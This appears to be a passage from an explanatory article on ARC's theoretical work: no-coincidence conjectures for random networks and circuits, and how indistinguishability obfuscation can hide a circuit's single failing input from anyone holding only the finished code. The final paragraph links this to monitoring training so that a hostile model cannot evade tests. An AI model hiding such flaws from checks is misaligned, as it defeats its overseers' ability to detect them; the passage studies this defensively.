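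ReLU doesn't meet this condition, because its average is 0.3989. If two unrelated inputs have first-layer signals that are uncorrelated across random weights, the correlation rises to about 0.32 after one ReLU layer and about 0.49 after two, so deeper networks give more similar outputs for different inputs. Subtracting 0.3989 from the ReLU keeps the correlation at zero.

Dunbar and Aaronson's conjecture has the same form as ARC's, with a property of the network in place of Z, and V must again reject 99% of random networks whatever advice it is given. They don't take a position on whether the conjecture is true. One difficulty is that the remaining dependence between outputs shrinks only in proportion to 1/width, so making it exponentially small may require exponentially wide networks. In June 2026, Winer still presented the underlying no-coincidence principle as a guiding idea for ARC's research.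 Winer's argument about random reversible circuits relied on another conjecture, that even fairly small circuits of this kind behave like random permutations.

A proof of either version would support ARC's belief that striking behaviour always has a reason that someone can write down and check. It would help less with judging individual cases. V only accepts or rejects claims about one kind of behaviour, so it couldn't classify a method that estimates a network's average loss. V might also accept advice that nobody would call an explanation.

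### What obfuscation hides

A reason may exist even when nobody can find it by studying the finished network. An indistinguishability obfuscator scrambles programs so that, if two programs of the same size compute the same function, nobody can feasibly tell their scrambled versions apart. Christiano and colleagues sketch an argument that such scrambling can hide even the fact that a circuit always outputs 1:

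1. Start with a circuit C that outputs 1 on every m-bit input. Choose a one-way function g on strings of m + 1 bits, which is easy to compute but infeasible to reverse, and suppose that it never gives two strings the same value.
2. Build a circuit C′ that copies C, except that it outputs 0 on an input z if g(0z), the value of g on z with a 0 in front, equals a chosen target.
3. If the string that g turns into the target begins with 1, no z meets the condition, and C′ always outputs 1. If the string begins with 0, exactly one z does, and C′ outputs 0 there. Nobody can feasibly tell which is the case.
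4. When C′ always outputs 1, its scrambled version looks the same as the scrambled C. So the scrambled C also can't be told apart from a circuit that fails on one hidden input.

If an efficient method could find a proof that the scrambled C always outputs 1, it would distinguish C from the circuit with the hidden failure, for which no valid proof exists. So if the cryptographic assumptions are right, there is no such method. Sampling wouldn't help either, because with 256-bit inputs, each random run has about one chance in 10⁷⁷ of finding the failure.

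The limit applies to finding the reason from the scrambled code alone. Whoever scrambled the circuit could supply the original and the random choices used. Anyone could then repeat the scrambling, check that it gives the same code, and study the original. Obfuscation therefore doesn't refute the mainline matching sampling principle or the no-coincidence conjecture, which require only that good advice exists.

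The problem is more serious for anyone who has only the finished weights, which is why ARC wants to watch training. Winer believes such monitoring is necessary for tests that a hostile model can't evade. Winer also suspects a connection between training history and compression, because a short program that rebuilds a network may amount to a description of how training produced it. A definition that accepted only explanations derived from finished weights would exclude the original circuit and the record of its scrambling, which together explain the scrambled circuit completely.
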